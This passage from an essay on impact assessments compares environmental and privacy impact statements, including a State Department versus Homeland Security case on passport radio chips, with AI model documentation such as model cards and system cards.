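Critics have argued from the start that agencies choose a project first and write the statement to defend it. In 1973, the law professor Joseph Sax predicted that laws like the Act would produce little except material for law reviews and work for environmental consultants. Agencies have an incentive to defend a project they have often spent years planning. They also choose the alternatives, so they can make their favourite look good by comparing it with options that nobody would want.

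Thompson and Wetzel, two Montana state officials who did this work, agreed. They complained in the Environment Canada volume that many studies gave environmental effects only token attention and compared the alternatives almost entirely on cost and engineering.

Defenders reply that critics are looking at the wrong projects, because agencies drop or redesign the proposals that would look worst in a statement before they write one. Suppose 100 road proposals reach an agency. Staff drop 20 after a first look at the likely damage, redesign 60 so that they need only a short assessment, and write full statements on the last 20. The agency then approves 19 of those 20 as proposed. Anyone who read only the statements would conclude that 95 per cent of them changed nothing, although the Act had affected at least 80 of the 100 proposals.

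The reply is plausible but convenient, because it would explain any number of statements that changed nothing. Staff might have dropped the 20 roads anyway because building them would have cost too much. To find out, researchers would need early maps, budgets and emails from a sample of proposals, including those that never reached a statement. They would also need similar proposals that the Act didn't cover. Similar evidence is missing for Canada's scoring form because agencies don't publish its early drafts.

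Both sides expect the published statement to have little influence on the agency's final choice. They disagree about whether knowing it would have to write the statement influenced the agency's earlier choices.

### Two agencies with the same privacy duty

Bamberger and Mulligan (2008), in *Privacy Decisionmaking in Administrative Agencies*, studied privacy impact assessments, which Congress had roughly modelled on environmental impact statements. Since 2002, US federal agencies have had to write one before they develop or buy a computer system that holds personal information. Under government guidance, they should identify the risks, discuss alternatives and explain the final design. But the law didn't require public consultation, and by 2008 nobody had challenged an assessment in court. In those respects, the assessments were closer to most AI documentation than to environmental impact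 statements.

Bamberger and Mulligan compared two agencies that wanted to put radio chips in travel documents. A device can read such a chip without touching it, so a stranger might be able to identify the person carrying it.

| | State Department | Department of Homeland Security |
|---|---|---|
| Document with the chip | US passports | Arrival and departure forms for foreign visitors |
| Length of assessment | Under two pages | Two assessments, of 8 and 33 pages |
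| Privacy risks of the design | Not mentioned | Listed, with a response to each |
| Data on the chip | The holder's details and photograph | A number linked to a separate database |

State Department staff had discussed the danger of strangers reading the radio chips in passports as early as January 2003. But the department left the chips out of its assessment, and it did not order tests of the passport's vulnerability until February 2005, months after finishing the assessment.

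After public criticism of the proposed rule, the agency delayed the passport's launch by a year and added encryption, an access code and a cover that blocks unauthorised reading. These changes came from the separate process for commenting on regulations, not from the assessment. Nobody reconsidered whether a passport needed a radio chip. Bamberger and Mulligan think this is typical of late comments, which tend to change only minor details of a design.

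They offer three explanations for Homeland Security's better work:

- Its privacy officer, Nuala O'Connor Kelly, had high status and unusual independence. Congress had created her post, she reported directly to the head of the department, and she insisted on speaking to Congress without others editing her reports.
- She hired lawyers, technologists and other privacy specialists, and placed privacy staff inside individual programmes, including the one for foreign visitors.
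- She helped set up an outside committee of experts to question officials about their projects.

The first two explanations resemble Taylor's findings about environmental units. The third can't explain the quality of the two 2004 assessments, because the committee's members weren't appointed until February 2005, though the committee could have influenced the programme afterwards. Homeland Security abandoned the chips in 2007 because they couldn't show that the person leaving the country was the one who had entered. Bamberger and Mulligan believe the privacy process helped expose such problems, but the technical failure alone might have been enough to end their use.

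We can't separate these causes from other differences using only two cases. For example, Homeland Security was a new department without settled habits, and the State Department was following an international passport standard. Another limitation is that much of the account of Kelly's work comes from an interview with her. But the contrast between the departments went beyond one project. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2008) told the US Senate that most State Department assessments were one or two pages long, compared with 25 to 35 at Homeland Security.

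Ranking the agencies by document counts would have reversed their order. In the government's 2006 figures, Homeland Security lacked a complete, up-to-date assessment for 76 per cent of the systems that needed one. The State Department reported having assessments for 151 per cent of its systems, an impossible figure that Bamberger and Mulligan attribute to differences in terminology.

Homeland Security's advantage also depended on particular people. After Kelly resigned, her post was empty for ten months, and her successor had less privacy expertise and asserted the office's authority less. A new department head moved some of that authority to a central policy office. The legal duty to write assessments stayed the same.

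The Act itself nearly failed in the same way. According to Bamberger and Mulligan, Congress provided no oversight at first, and many agencies resisted. Compliance improved after the Council issued detailed guidance and judges began to halt projects. Events in 2025 and 2026 have weakened both the guidance and the courts' role, so researchers can now study whether agencies keep their environmental specialists and habits without them.

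### Applying the model to algorithms

Selbst (2021), in *An Institutional View Of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, asks what would happen if the law required companies to assess their own algorithms. He thinks impact assessments are most useful when a project's effects are hard to measure, its builders know the most about them but have little reason to investigate, and the public can't find out any other way. The vendor of the loan model is in this position. It could find out in an afternoon that the model rejects 14 per cent of good payers under 25, which applicants have almost no way to discover.

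Selbst separates two goals. The first is to make developers think about harm early enough to prevent it. He expects this to work only in companies that feel a social obligation, because the others will do no more than compliance requires. The second is to produce a record of what developers decided and why, which lawmakers could use to write better rules later. He considers this worthwhile whatever the company's motives.

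The environmental evidence suggests Selbst may be too pessimistic about the first goal, if there is enforcement. Although the Army Corps didn't set out to protect fish, it hired people who did, and courts gave it a reason to listen to them. The second goal looks harder than he suggests, because a reluctant company can write forecasts as vague as the one about St Paul's schools, and lawmakers would learn very little from them. Selbst doesn't think assessments will be enough on their own, and he accepts that some uses, such as facial recognition, may need stricter rules straight away.

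Metcalf et al. (2021) argue that an assessment measures "impacts", which people have to define, and that the definition can diverge from the harm it is supposed to represent. For the bank, the impact might be a gap in error rates between age groups, while the harm is that a 23-year-old can't replace the car she needs for work. If the vendor closes the gap by wrongly rejecting more people over 25, the measured impact disappears but more people are harmed.

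AI documents share only some of the features of an environmental statement:

| Feature | Environmental statement | Most AI documents |
|---|---|---|
| Author | The agency that wants to build or approve the project | The developer, or the organisation using the system |
| Forecasts | Effects on wildlife, traffic, jobs and so on | Risk ratings and expected failures |
| Timing | Before the decision | At release or later |
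| Alternatives | Required, including doing nothing | Rarely discussed |
| Public comment on a draft | Long required by regulation | Almost never |
| Lawsuits over a poor document | Opponents of the project can sue | Usually only a public authority can act, if anyone can |

A comparison of alternatives would be the easiest feature to add. A bank's assessment could compare the vendor's model with a simpler scoring formula, the same model without applicants' addresses, and the bank's current loan officers. The comparison might favour the model, since loan officers can be biased too. A model card gives only the model's error rates, so the bank can't use it to tell whether another option would be better.

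A comment period is harder to arrange. A frontier developer that published a draft system card a month before launch would reveal its plans to competitors and perhaps some weaknesses to attackers. Showing the draft to a government institute avoids most of this, but it leaves out the people most likely to object. The bank has less excuse, because it could consult consumer groups about a loan model before using it and reveal little of value.

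A right to sue would probably do the most to make developers take the document seriously, and it would also make the document longer. Timing is also a problem, because OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and GPT-6.2 in November, and at that pace many generations of models would come out during a 2.2-year review. The environmental timetable could suit slower decisions much better, such as whether a government should use software to assess benefit claims.

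AI developers can check some forecasts sooner than dam builders can. Culhane's team preferred projects with five years of data after completion, whereas a developer can see within weeks how often its model fails in ordinary use. If a vendor forecast that its model would wrongly reject no more than 6 per cent of good payers in any age group, a bank could start testing that by approving a random sample of the applicants the model had rejected and seeing who repaid. Anthropic's rating of "low" for the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is much harder to test, because several years without a catastrophe would be consistent with both a low risk and a considerably higher one.
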